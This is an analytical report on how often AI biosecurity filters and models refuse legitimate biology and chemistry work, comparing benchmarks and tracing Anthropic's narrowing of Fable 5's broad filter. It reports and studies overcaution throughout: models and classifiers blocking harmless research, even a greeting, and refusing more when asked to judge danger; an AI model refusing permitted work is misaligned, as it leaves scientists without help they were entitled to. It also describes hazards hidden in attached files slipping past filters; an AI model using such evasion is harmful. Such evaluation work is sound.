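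A filter with low precision can still be tolerable to use. The filter in the example above blocks one harmless request in 200, and a researcher who loses requests at that rate may hardly notice. Precision matters much more to the staff who act on flags. If they closed the account behind every flagged request, about 98% of the closures would affect harmless users. For half the flags to be correct at this base rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

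A second check can help a lot because harmful requests are less rare among those it reviews. In the example, the first check flags about 5,100 requests, of which 1.9% are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all requests. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 90 harmful and 25 harmless requests would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 78%. Real checks rarely make independent mistakes, since the same harmless passage about growing viruses may trigger both.

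### A small risk at every step

Even a low false-positive rate per request can stop many automated research runs, because an AI agent may make dozens of requests to finish one analysis. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of blocking each of 30 steps, independently of the others. The chance that a run gets through all 30 is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the filter stops about 45% of runs. To stop only 5% of runs, its chance of blocking each step would have to be about 0.17%.

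The 2% and the 30 steps are illustrative, and the assumption that each step is blocked independently is unrealistic. If the filter blocked every step of 2% of projects and no steps of the others, the average over all steps would still be 2%, but only 2% of runs would stop. Restarting wouldn't help scientists on the blocked projects, because every attempt would fail.

Real blocks seem to cluster in this way. In September 2026, LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times and found that refusals were "not random". The model refused all of the longest tasks. It almost always refused work on pathogens, much of which Anthropic intends to restrict, and never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

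Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the agent had already run four commands. About 40% of these interrupted runs had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology, and LatchBio suspects that the raw data set off the block. This is plausible because Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Each step can bring in new text, so the risk of a block may rise as the run goes on.

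The refusal rate also depends on the software in which the model runs. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. A per-request rate from a chat service is therefore a poor predictor of how many automated runs will finish. A team can get a better estimate by counting completed runs in the software it uses. It should separately count runs that finish on a fallback model, because the stronger model didn't do all the work in those runs.

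### Two figures for Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Soon after, seconds0's independent *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reported that the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure.

The questions came from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Anthropic had also used to test an early filter. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each separately through Claude Code, asking only for the letter of the right answer. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body restores its energy stores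 after hard exercise. The filter blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions. This is fairly strong evidence that Fable 5's filter caused the blocks. If the prompts' wording or a fault in the test software had caused them, Opus 4.8 should have failed on at least some of the same questions.

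Both figures can be true because one is a share of test questions and the other is a share of sessions. Half of the test questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and the filter blocked 72% of that half. Most Fable 5 sessions are about something else, such as code or a business document. Suppose that 4% of sessions contain one question like those in the test, that the filter blocks 72% of those questions, and that nothing else triggers it. Fallbacks then occur in 2.9% of sessions. They would not exceed 5% until almost 7% of sessions contained such a question.

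By the same reasoning, the 36% depends partly on which subjects the test included. The rate would have been 72% with only the four life-science and chemistry subjects and zero with only the other four, so the result for each subject is more informative than the overall rate.

The figures also count different kinds of block. Anthropic's figure includes every fallback, justified or not, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful one. It appeared in the launch announcement, so it presumably came from use before the general release. The 36% counts every block on a harmless question as a false positive, including those in virology, where seconds0 had expected blocks. Without virology and computer security, the other subject where seconds0 expected blocks, the rate is still 36% (32 of 90).

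The test result is consistent with the very broad biology filter Anthropic says it deliberately launched. But a biology student who had seen only the 5% figure would have had no reason to expect a question about giraffes to trigger it.

Other testers got a wide range of results from the same model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of the tasks in its test of office work (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects further results from Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents.

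| Who counted | Out of what | Share that triggered the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Office-work tasks | 2% |
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | All tasks in its main index | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many fields | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
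| seconds0 | 120 exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| seconds0 | The 60 questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology | 72% |
| Vals AI, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

An average can hide how much refusals lower a model's score on one benchmark. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

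### How much a small test can show

A sample of 120 questions leaves a good deal of room for chance. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated random samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest formula for a rate *p* measured on *n* questions is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

For 43 blocks in 120 questions, this gives 36% plus or minus about 9 percentage points. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 28% to 45%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many questions.

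The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but seconds0 took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and those may differ from the rest. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike the long, specific requests of a working scientist, which could trigger the filter more or less often.

The result also describes the filter only at the time of the test, as seconds0 warns, because Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new cyber classifier that Anthropic said would flag harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. The June test is still good evidence about the filter at launch, but it can't show what a biology student would experience now.

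### What zero errors prove

The filter blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, which makes a high false-positive rate unlikely but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 10%, the filter would still let all 15 through about one time in five.

Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, worked out such a limit for their own system. BioFirewall checks plans for editing the human genome, including plans written by AI agents, and allows them, refuses them or flags them for human review. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans. To find the upper bound, they looked for the highest refusal rate, *p*, at which a run of 288 plans without a refusal would still happen 5% of the time:

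(1 − *p*)²⁸⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1.03%

Zero refusals in 288 plans is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the rate when there are no errors. The exact bound is 2.95% for 100 harmless cases with no errors, and about 18% for the 15 computer-security questions. To establish a rate below 0.05% this way, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless requests with no errors.

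The calculation assumes that the plans are independent, and Mahaboob Ali and colleagues acknowledge that theirs aren't. They generated 280 of the 288 plans from one template by changing the name of the gene. Another seven differed only in the length of the DNA to be deleted, and the last was a plan for a mouse model of disease. If BioFirewall accepts one plan from a template, it will very likely accept the others, so the test is closer to three trials than to 288. With three trials and no refusals, the upper bound is 63.2%.

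The BioFirewall paper reports both bounds and claims no guarantee for real use. Its count includes only outright refusals, so it leaves out any plan that BioFirewall held for human review, although the researcher would still have to wait. Testing more gene names in the same template would do little to improve the estimate, but testing thirty plans that differed in kind, with none refused, would lower the upper bound to 9.5%.

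## How to test a filter on legitimate biology

Much of the result depends on who chooses the thirty plans, even when the plans differ in kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless tasks in one 2026 benchmark, about 44% of the legitimate tasks in a second, and at most about 2% of the harmless questions in a third. All three figures combine filter blocks with the model's own refusals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare.

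The 58% comes from RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues published in May. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reported in July how AI agents handled whole research tasks with data files attached. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on single questions. Each team included both work that a system should refuse and work it should help with.

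| | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate work | 47 design tasks on harmless human proteins | 61 tasks adapted from published research | 144 questions that any user should be able to ask |
| Risky work | 47 tasks in a middle risk tier, 47 in the highest, and 15 openly harmful requests | 46 tasks with a concealed hazard | 398 questions on high-risk or dual-use topics |
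| Format | One request, one answer | An agent with files and tools | One request, one answer |
| Systems tested | 19 models, five runs each | 16 combinations of model and software, three runs each | 52 models, ten runs each |
| Refusal of legitimate work | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% | About 0% to 24% |
| Refusal of risky work | 0% to 100% (highest tier) | 1% to 62% | 5.6% to 96.4% |

### What counts as legitimate

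The antivenom chemist's request would get a different label in each test. In RefusalBench it belongs to the highest risk tier, so a refusal counts as correct. BioSecBench-Refusal includes almost the same request as a routine task, in which the agent gets the structure of a cobra toxin and has to design peptides that bind to it. Refusing that task counts against the system. BioTIER classifies general protein engineering as open to everyone and toxin engineering as something a public model should refuse, and a toxin binder doesn't fit neatly into either group.

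Wintermute and colleagues attached a published study to every routine task, to show that working scientists do this kind of analysis. They argue that a system that refuses such a task is stricter than the journals. That's true, but a journal knows who the authors are and judges finished work, whereas a filter usually has only an anonymous request. They also say that their routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. Some of the refusals are therefore intended, so the range of 7% to 74% shows how strictly the services treat publishable research, not how often they block it by mistake.

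Of BioTIER's 398 risky questions, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, which Marshall and colleagues would put off limits to nearly everyone. The other 149 form a middle group on dual-use research that they would open to verified scientists, including ways to measure how much virus a sample contains, animal models of severe disease, and biosafety paperwork. This may be routine work for a virologist. But BioTIER measures how a model responds to the general public, so a model scores higher if it refuses these questions.

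A tester can avoid much of the confusion by labelling every task under the filter's published rules before running any, and by reporting blocks on permitted and restricted work separately. None of the three teams did this using each developer's own rules. Labelling takes expert time, and the rules differ between companies and change within months. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would need to judge each refusal in their middle tier to determine whether it was justified.

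### Changing only the target

If a filter blocks a question about a toxin but allows one about cancer, the cause may be the toxin or some other difference between the questions. Weidener and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by writing their tasks in matched sets of three.

One set has three prompts, each requesting a protein that binds tightly to a different target. The first target is EGFR, a human protein that many cancer drugs act on. The second is a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, which laboratories handle at biosafety level 3 of 4. The third is a *Staphylococcus aureus* enterotoxin that is on the US list of select agents. All three prompts break the work into the same steps as the antivenom chemist's request.

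Across all 47 sets, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the tasks on human proteins, 92% of those in the middle tier and 100% of those in the highest. Grok 4.20 refused 3%, 54% and 82%. Because the steps stay the same within a set, the target most likely explains these increases.

The match is imperfect because the enterotoxin prompt names a different design program from the EGFR prompt and sets a higher goal for binding strength. It also contains the words "select agent", which a scientist working on the toxin might never type.

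Matching also lets testers compare kinds of work. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of structure-prediction tasks, 34% of binder-design tasks and 84% of enzyme-design tasks. They refused every task on making a protein more stable, although there were only three such sets. The average refusal rate on harmless tasks therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a tester who wants to know how a filter will affect an enzyme laboratory should use enzyme tasks.

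Testers can rerun the same prompts on a new version of a model to see what has changed. When Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 in the test, Anthropic's service refused 23 more of the 141 prompts and didn't stop refusing any. Harmless human proteins were the subject of 21 of the 23, and the refusal rate on that tier rose from 33% to 77%.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than testing a new one, so adding prompts narrows a confidence interval faster than adding runs. Weidener and colleagues ran 47 prompts five times each and give Opus 4.6's 33% a confidence interval of about 28% to 40%, calculated as if all 235 runs were independent. If runs of the same prompt nearly always agree, the effective sample size is closer to 47, and the interval widens to about 22% to 48%.

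### Youden's J

A filter can refuse nearly every risky request simply by refusing nearly every request. Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing, subtracts one refusal rate from the other:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 1 for a filter that refuses all the risky prompts and none of the harmless ones. It is 0 for a filter that refuses both at the same rate, whether that rate is 2% or 98%, and negative for one that refuses harmless prompts more often. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in RefusalBench, at 94.6%, but it refused 95.3% of the highest-risk tier and 91.5% of the harmless one, so its J is 0.953 − 0.915, or about 0.04. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest refusal rate, at 0.1%, and its J is also close to zero.

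| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Highest-tier prompts refused | J | Openly harmful prompts refused | J using those instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
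| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

The comparison between the two Claude versions shows that J falls when a model becomes stricter without catching more misuse. Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the highest tier, so Opus 4.7 couldn't improve there by being stricter. It only refused more harmless work, and J fell by about two thirds.

The last two columns use a separate set of 15 requests that openly aim at harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini appears to discriminate poorly on the first version of J and extremely well on the second, because it helped with most of the toxin and pathogen tasks but refused nearly all the openly harmful requests. Someone who thinks antidote research should be allowed will find the second version fairer. However, its 15 harmful requests are an easy test because a serious attacker would be less blunt.

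The paper ranks models by the first version, while the online leaderboard that Weidener and colleagues maintain uses the second, so the order differs. The leaderboard also has a later result for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three AI judges before that run, so the improvement over Opus 4.7 is a little uncertain.

J, unlike precision, doesn't change with the proportion of harmful requests in the test set. But it gives a percentage point of missed harmful requests the same weight as a percentage point of blocked research, and few people would weigh the two exactly equally. Grok 4.20 has a higher J than Opus 4.6, yet it let through 18% of the highest-tier tasks, while Opus 4.6 let through none. A developer who believes those tasks are dangerous could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6.

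### Single questions or whole tasks

Single questions take little effort to run, and another tester can repeat them exactly, but they miss blocks that come partway through a project. Wintermute and colleagues therefore gave each agent a workspace containing sequence files, protein structures or protocols, and recorded everything the agent did.

The files also made it possible to hide the hazard. In one published example, the user asks for help producing and purifying a protein and identifies it only by an attached sequence file. The request reads like everyday laboratory work, but the protein is toxic, and the agent can discover this only by analysing the sequence.

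Nearly every combination of model and software refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, giving a negative J. The gap grew as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. Claude Opus models refused more than other models in both groups. Overall, most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

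An agent "accepts" a hazardous task if it attempts an answer, even a useless one, so the test measures whether the agent notices danger, not how much harm it could do. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced nothing the team could score. The reported rates count runs without output as unblocked, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher.

In a second version of the test, the agents had to decide whether someone should accept each task and give a reason, instead of doing the task themselves. Wintermute and colleagues wanted to learn whether reasoning about the biology would help a model find hazards that a filter misses. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when asked to do them.

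That is a small gain, and it may not reflect better judgement. When GPT-5.5 judged tasks in the agent program Pi, the model itself refused 20% of routine work, compared with 4% in the ordinary version. The instruction to look for danger seems to have made it more suspicious of everything. The team calls the result preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few of the models' own decisions were left to study.

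### Telling a filter block from a model refusal

Testers need to distinguish filter blocks from model refusals so they can tell the developer what to fix. Wintermute and colleagues first searched each run's record for signs of a provider's filter. OpenAI's service returns a sentence about "limited access to this content for safety reasons", xAI's returns a message that the content violates its usage guidelines, and Anthropic's returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If none of these appeared, an AI judge read the whole run and decided whether the model itself had declined.

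The sign of a filter block is less clear for Anthropic than for the other two, because on Fable 5, at least, a refusal by the model itself can produce the same sign. If the same was true of the older Claude models in this test, some of the blocks that Wintermute and colleagues attribute to the filter were refusals by the model. A tester should record the policy-area label as well as the stop reason.

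In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues report that 99.8% of the Claude refusals cite safety policy as the reason, which they read as a sign of an automatic filter. But their coding rule automatically assigns that reason to filtered responses without showing them to a judge, so much of the 99.8% may reflect the rule. Their follow-up run provides better evidence of a filter, because Anthropic's service had already marked most refusals as filtered.

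Empty answers are also hard to score, because a model may return nothing when a filter stops it, when it reaches its output limit while reasoning, or when the connection fails. Marshall and colleagues looked first for a stop reason that indicates a filter. If there was none and the answer was empty, they scored the model's written reasoning, and counted a refusal only if they couldn't recover that reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives BioTIER results for a model called Beam, counts every empty answer as a refusal. The same model could score differently under the two rules.

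Something similar may explain why Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of harmless design tasks in RefusalBench, but fewer than 30% of the risky questions and hardly any of the harmless ones in BioTIER. The tasks were different, and the two teams may also have accessed the model through different services or handled failed answers differently. Until someone explains the gap, the 94.6% at the top of RefusalBench's range is weak evidence that Kimi is a cautious model.

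AI judges, which all three teams used, also make mistakes. In the RefusalBench follow-up, one of the three judges labelled 58% of the responses it reviewed as having no real content. Weidener and colleagues checked them by hand and found long technical answers. Counting those labels as refusals would have put DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without standing instructions at 93% instead of 15%. Any tester who relies on an AI judge should therefore read a sample of the answers.

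The judges also need a rule for partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the prompts in RefusalBench's highest tier, but the share rises to 81% if partial, hedged answers count as refusals. BioTIER's judges decided only whether an answer contained the substance of what the user wanted, so an answer with warnings counted as an answer, and general background in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. A scientist would probably judge the answers in much the same way.

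### Do filters react to the wording?

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that current safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology involved. Their main evidence is that refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks rose and fell together across the 16 combinations of model and software, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight line). They take this as a sign that the text itself triggers both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", and even the disguised tasks contained some technical language that a filter might recognise.

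A high correlation between filters' refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks doesn't by itself show that the filters can't tell the two apart. Three filters could understand biology well and differ only in how cautious their developers are. They might refuse 10%, 30% and 60% of routine tasks, and 20%, 50% and 90% of hazardous ones. Each filter refuses hazardous tasks more often than routine ones, yet the correlation is above 0.99. The correlation shows that strict filters are strict about both kinds of task, but it doesn't explain why.

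The higher refusal rate on routine work is better evidence, since a filter that detected the danger should refuse hazardous tasks more often. But the hazard was in a file, and a filter that checks the opening message runs before the file is opened, when there is nothing dangerous to detect. The two groups of tasks also differ not only in vocabulary but also in topic and data. Neither benchmark ran a cleaner experiment, such as keeping the wording fixed and swapping a harmless file for a hazardous one, or describing the same harmless project once in plain terms and once in alarming ones.

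RefusalBench partly tests whether Claude's filter looks only for the names of pathogens and toxins. The refusal rate for work on harmless human proteins ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the task, whereas a filter that looked only for those names should treat all such work alike. Weidener and colleagues think the filter responds to how directly someone could use the answer. They say they can't rule out keywords, because they didn't vary the wording, and a filter could also learn to flag a phrase like "enzyme design".

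LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six publicly downloadable filters on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal, which LatchBio staff helped to write. There was no AI model behind the filters, so every block came from a filter. LatchBio also pasted the contents of the data files into the text, so the hazard was in the text that the filters checked.

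| Filter | Hazardous tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than 50% | Below −0.26 |

Mistral's Shieldstral gives each text a score and lets the user set the threshold. Shieldstral scored a random hazardous task higher than a random routine one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, and LatchBio found no threshold that gave a useful result.

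The legitimate tasks that the filters blocked most often contained the name of a disease or a known hazard. Five of the six filters blocked a set of genetic tools for *Salmonella*, a gene drive meant to control malaria, and a mouse-model task related to multiple sclerosis. Four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 used its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on legitimate work and 3 times on hazardous work. It often caught the hazardous work under a category for abusing computer code, perhaps because the text contained scripts and sequences.

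This is fairly strong evidence that these filters respond to alarming names. It doesn't apply to the filters on Claude or ChatGPT, whose makers trained them specifically on biological or chemical misuse. Most of the six are general safety filters that look for things like hate speech and violence, and long DNA sequences made one of them produce gibberish. LatchBio's main measure, the share of all 73 tasks that a filter got right, is also hard to interpret. Llama Guard 4 came first with 58%, but a filter that never blocks anything would get 40 of the 73 right, or 55%.

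A later result suggests that the pattern in BioSecBench-Refusal isn't inevitable. xAI's published figures for Grok 4.6 give a J of at least 0.24. According to LatchBio, nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than a filter. The model helped with tasks to neutralise a toxin and declined tasks to redesign one, which is the distinction the antivenom chemist needs. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did worse in LatchBio's tests, and LatchBio doesn't describe what xAI changed.

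### Catching more without blocking more

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, argues that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. If so, developers don't always have to block more legitimate research to make a model safer.

The best example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Marshall and colleagues tested in May and again on 2 July with the same questions. Its refusal rate on the risky set rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless set changed by no more than about two percentage points. None of its refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of those in July did, so Google had evidently added or changed a filter between the two tests.

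The finding has limits, because Gemini still answered about a quarter of the risky questions in July. The eight Claude models that refused more than 90% of them answered only 76% to 89% of the harmless set. As a lax model becomes stricter, it may start refusing many more harmless questions only after it is already fairly strict.

The harmless set may also be too easy to show how much a filter hinders legitimate work. Most models answered more than 98% of it, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Its questions are generally shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones, while working scientists often have long, practical questions. BioTIER includes practical dual-use research in the group that public models are supposed to refuse, so if Google's new filter had blocked every virologist's laboratory questions, the benchmark could have counted that purely as an improvement.

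Other tests suggest that the choice of test set matters. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the prompts in its human pathology and molecular biology test sets. But GPT-5.4 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless questions. Using only one of these sets would give a tester the wrong idea of how the model responds to biologists in general.

SecureBio says that most of the harmless questions the strictest models refused were close to the boundary of danger, such as questions about biosafety rules or how pathogens evolve. The detailed results support this, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused a lot of questions on ordinary biology. It consistently refused 23 of the 60 questions near the boundary (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%), including three of the six on protein engineering. For Opus 4.7 the shares were 35% and 8%.

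Marshall and colleagues also retested three other models in July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the risky set had fallen from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. The two rates fell even though the models' names hadn't changed, so a comparison between two systems is safest when the tester runs both in the same week.

### Who wrote the tests, and who can check them

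The people who built these benchmarks have a stake in the results. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and describe refusals as an obstacle to automated protein design. BioSecBench-Refusal comes from two biotechnology companies, LatchBio and American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's lead authors, who describes his daily experience with AI in bioengineering as "one of frustration". SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, and several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no influence on its content or analysis.

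The results match these interests. The companies found that safeguards block a great deal of legitimate work, while SecureBio found that over-refusal is "a minority failure mode". The choice of tasks could explain the whole difference without anyone having manipulated the data, so the tasks are the first thing to examine.

Outsiders often struggle to check whether a test's prompts are labelled correctly. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts but withheld the 15 openly harmful ones. Wintermute and colleagues published two of their 107 tasks, and SecureBio shares BioTIER only on request. Secrecy keeps hazardous material out of circulation and makes it harder for developers to train a filter on the test. But it also usually prevents biologists from checking whether a task labelled "routine" is dangerous or a question labelled "risky" is harmless.

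None of the three papers tested Fable 5 and its broader biology filter. Their Claude figures describe the service in spring and early summer 2026.

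## Narrowing a filter that blocks too much biology and chemistry

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the filter to block almost all questions about biology, including plainly harmless ones. Two months later it narrowed the filter, which let most everyday questions through but helped professional researchers much less.

### Why Anthropic started with a broad filter

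For biology on Fable 5, Anthropic could wait for a precise filter, keep the older filter that covered only weapons questions, or block nearly everything and narrow the filter later. It chose the last option because waiting would have delayed the release by "weeks or months" for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

It rejected the older filter on the grounds that a short list of weapons topics could no longer be relied on to stop a skilled attacker. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably run active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

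A broad filter is quicker to build because recognising that a message is about biology is easier than telling vaccine research from weapons research. Mistakes at the edge of a broad filter also do little damage to safety, since the requests there are harmless. A narrow filter has to be accurate where harmless and dangerous requests look most alike, and Anthropic also has to test whether attackers can get a dangerous request past it by rewording.

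The revised filter came 59 days after the launch, so "weeks or months" seems a fair estimate. Delaying the launch that long would have gained biologists nothing, because the launch filter passed their questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway. Anthropic's decision compares less favourably with using the older filter, which would have let most biologists use Fable 5 from the first day. Whether denying them that was justified depends on how much the model would help a skilled attacker, which outsiders can't easily check.

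Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson used the phrase "overly conservative" in a statement to Business Insider (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

### What users ran into

When Business Insider asked Fable 5 some basic questions about cancer, the less capable model answered instead. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported for The Register that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had complained on X that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Anthropic had built the filter to catch nearly all biology, so the topic is enough to explain both examples, and neither shows that the word alone triggered the filter.

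Part of the frustration came from Anthropic's advertising. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash when users learned that an older model would answer their questions about biological and chemical research. In the same launch announcement, Anthropic had reported that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters. Ordinary customers were paying for the model but couldn't use that ability.

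Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly all of his sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the first message. One of those messages was just "hello!". He noted in his bug report, number 66657 in Claude Code's public tracker, that the model hadn't read any files or used any tools by then. The greeting set off the filter in six sessions in a row, according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026).

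Because a greeting contains nothing to flag, Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the text that Claude Code sends ahead of every message, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic's filters do check all of the model's input, but the standard text can't be the whole explanation, because the tester seconds0 also used Claude Code and the filter let through every mathematics and philosophy question. Something particular to Famulare's account or setup probably pushed the score over the threshold. It's also unclear which filter fired, so this may not have been a biology block.

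Rewording doesn't help with a block like this, because the user didn't write the text that caused it. The user may not notice the block either. Anthropic had promised to tell people whenever a weaker model took over, but Famulare and Hyrax both describe the switch in Claude Code as silent, so a user could easily blame Fable 5 for a poor answer that Opus 4.8 wrote.

Claburn lists several other bug reports. One user wanted help editing a résumé for a job in application security, a request more likely to have set off the cyber filter than the biology one. Another asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software unrelated to research. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

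These reports show that certain blocks happened, but not how common they were. People rarely report a session that went well, and Claburn notes that Claude has an estimated 18 to 30 million users, so even a small share of them can produce many complaints. Still, Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. The day after the launch, a spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards were too strict and that the company was working on false positives in biological research.

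### How Anthropic retrained the filter

The classifier learns from examples based on written rules, so to change what it blocks, Anthropic has to revise the rules and repeat much of the training. Anthropic says this took several weeks.

It began by rewriting the rules to describe permitted uses in detail. Suppose the old rules told the classifier to flag anything about viruses. The new ones might make an exception for explaining a patient's hepatitis test, and another for a school lesson on how viruses reproduce. (These rules are invented.)

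Anthropic then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. These reviewers can catch exceptions that are too narrow or too broad. A doctor might point out that patients ask about their viral load, the amount of virus in their blood, in words that also appear in virology papers. A biosecurity specialist might worry that an attacker could disguise a research question as a clinical one.

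The next step was to create new training data from the revised rules. The most useful examples are probably those close to the boundary, because a classifier trained only on easy harmless questions won't learn how to treat a question about viral load. These borderline examples are also the hardest to label correctly, but detailed rules help by leaving less to judgement.

Finally, Anthropic retrained the classifier and checked that it now allowed a wider range of harmless uses and would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The second check matters because a classifier can overgeneralize from an exception. After training on thousands of harmless questions about hepatitis tests, it might also block fewer requests about experiments on the hepatitis virus.

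Anthropic says the update moved the filter's boundary closer to the dangerous content and made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It doesn't say how much each change contributed, so some of the improvement may have come from a thinner safety margin.

### What the 85% measures

In August, Anthropic reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across its products. In September, it described the improvement as an 85% drop in how often the filter fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure appears to count every biology fallback, including those on research that Anthropic still restricts, which the September figure excludes.

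Suppose the launch filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 800 on everyday questions and 200 on restricted research. If the everyday fallbacks fell by 85% and the research ones didn't change, 120 everyday and 200 research fallbacks would remain, so the total would fall by only 68%.

An 85% drop would leave only 150 fallbacks. If restricted requests still trigger the filter every time, at most 150 of the original fallbacks were on restricted requests. So if the August wording is accurate and the test used the same requests before and after, at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were on requests that the new filter lets through.

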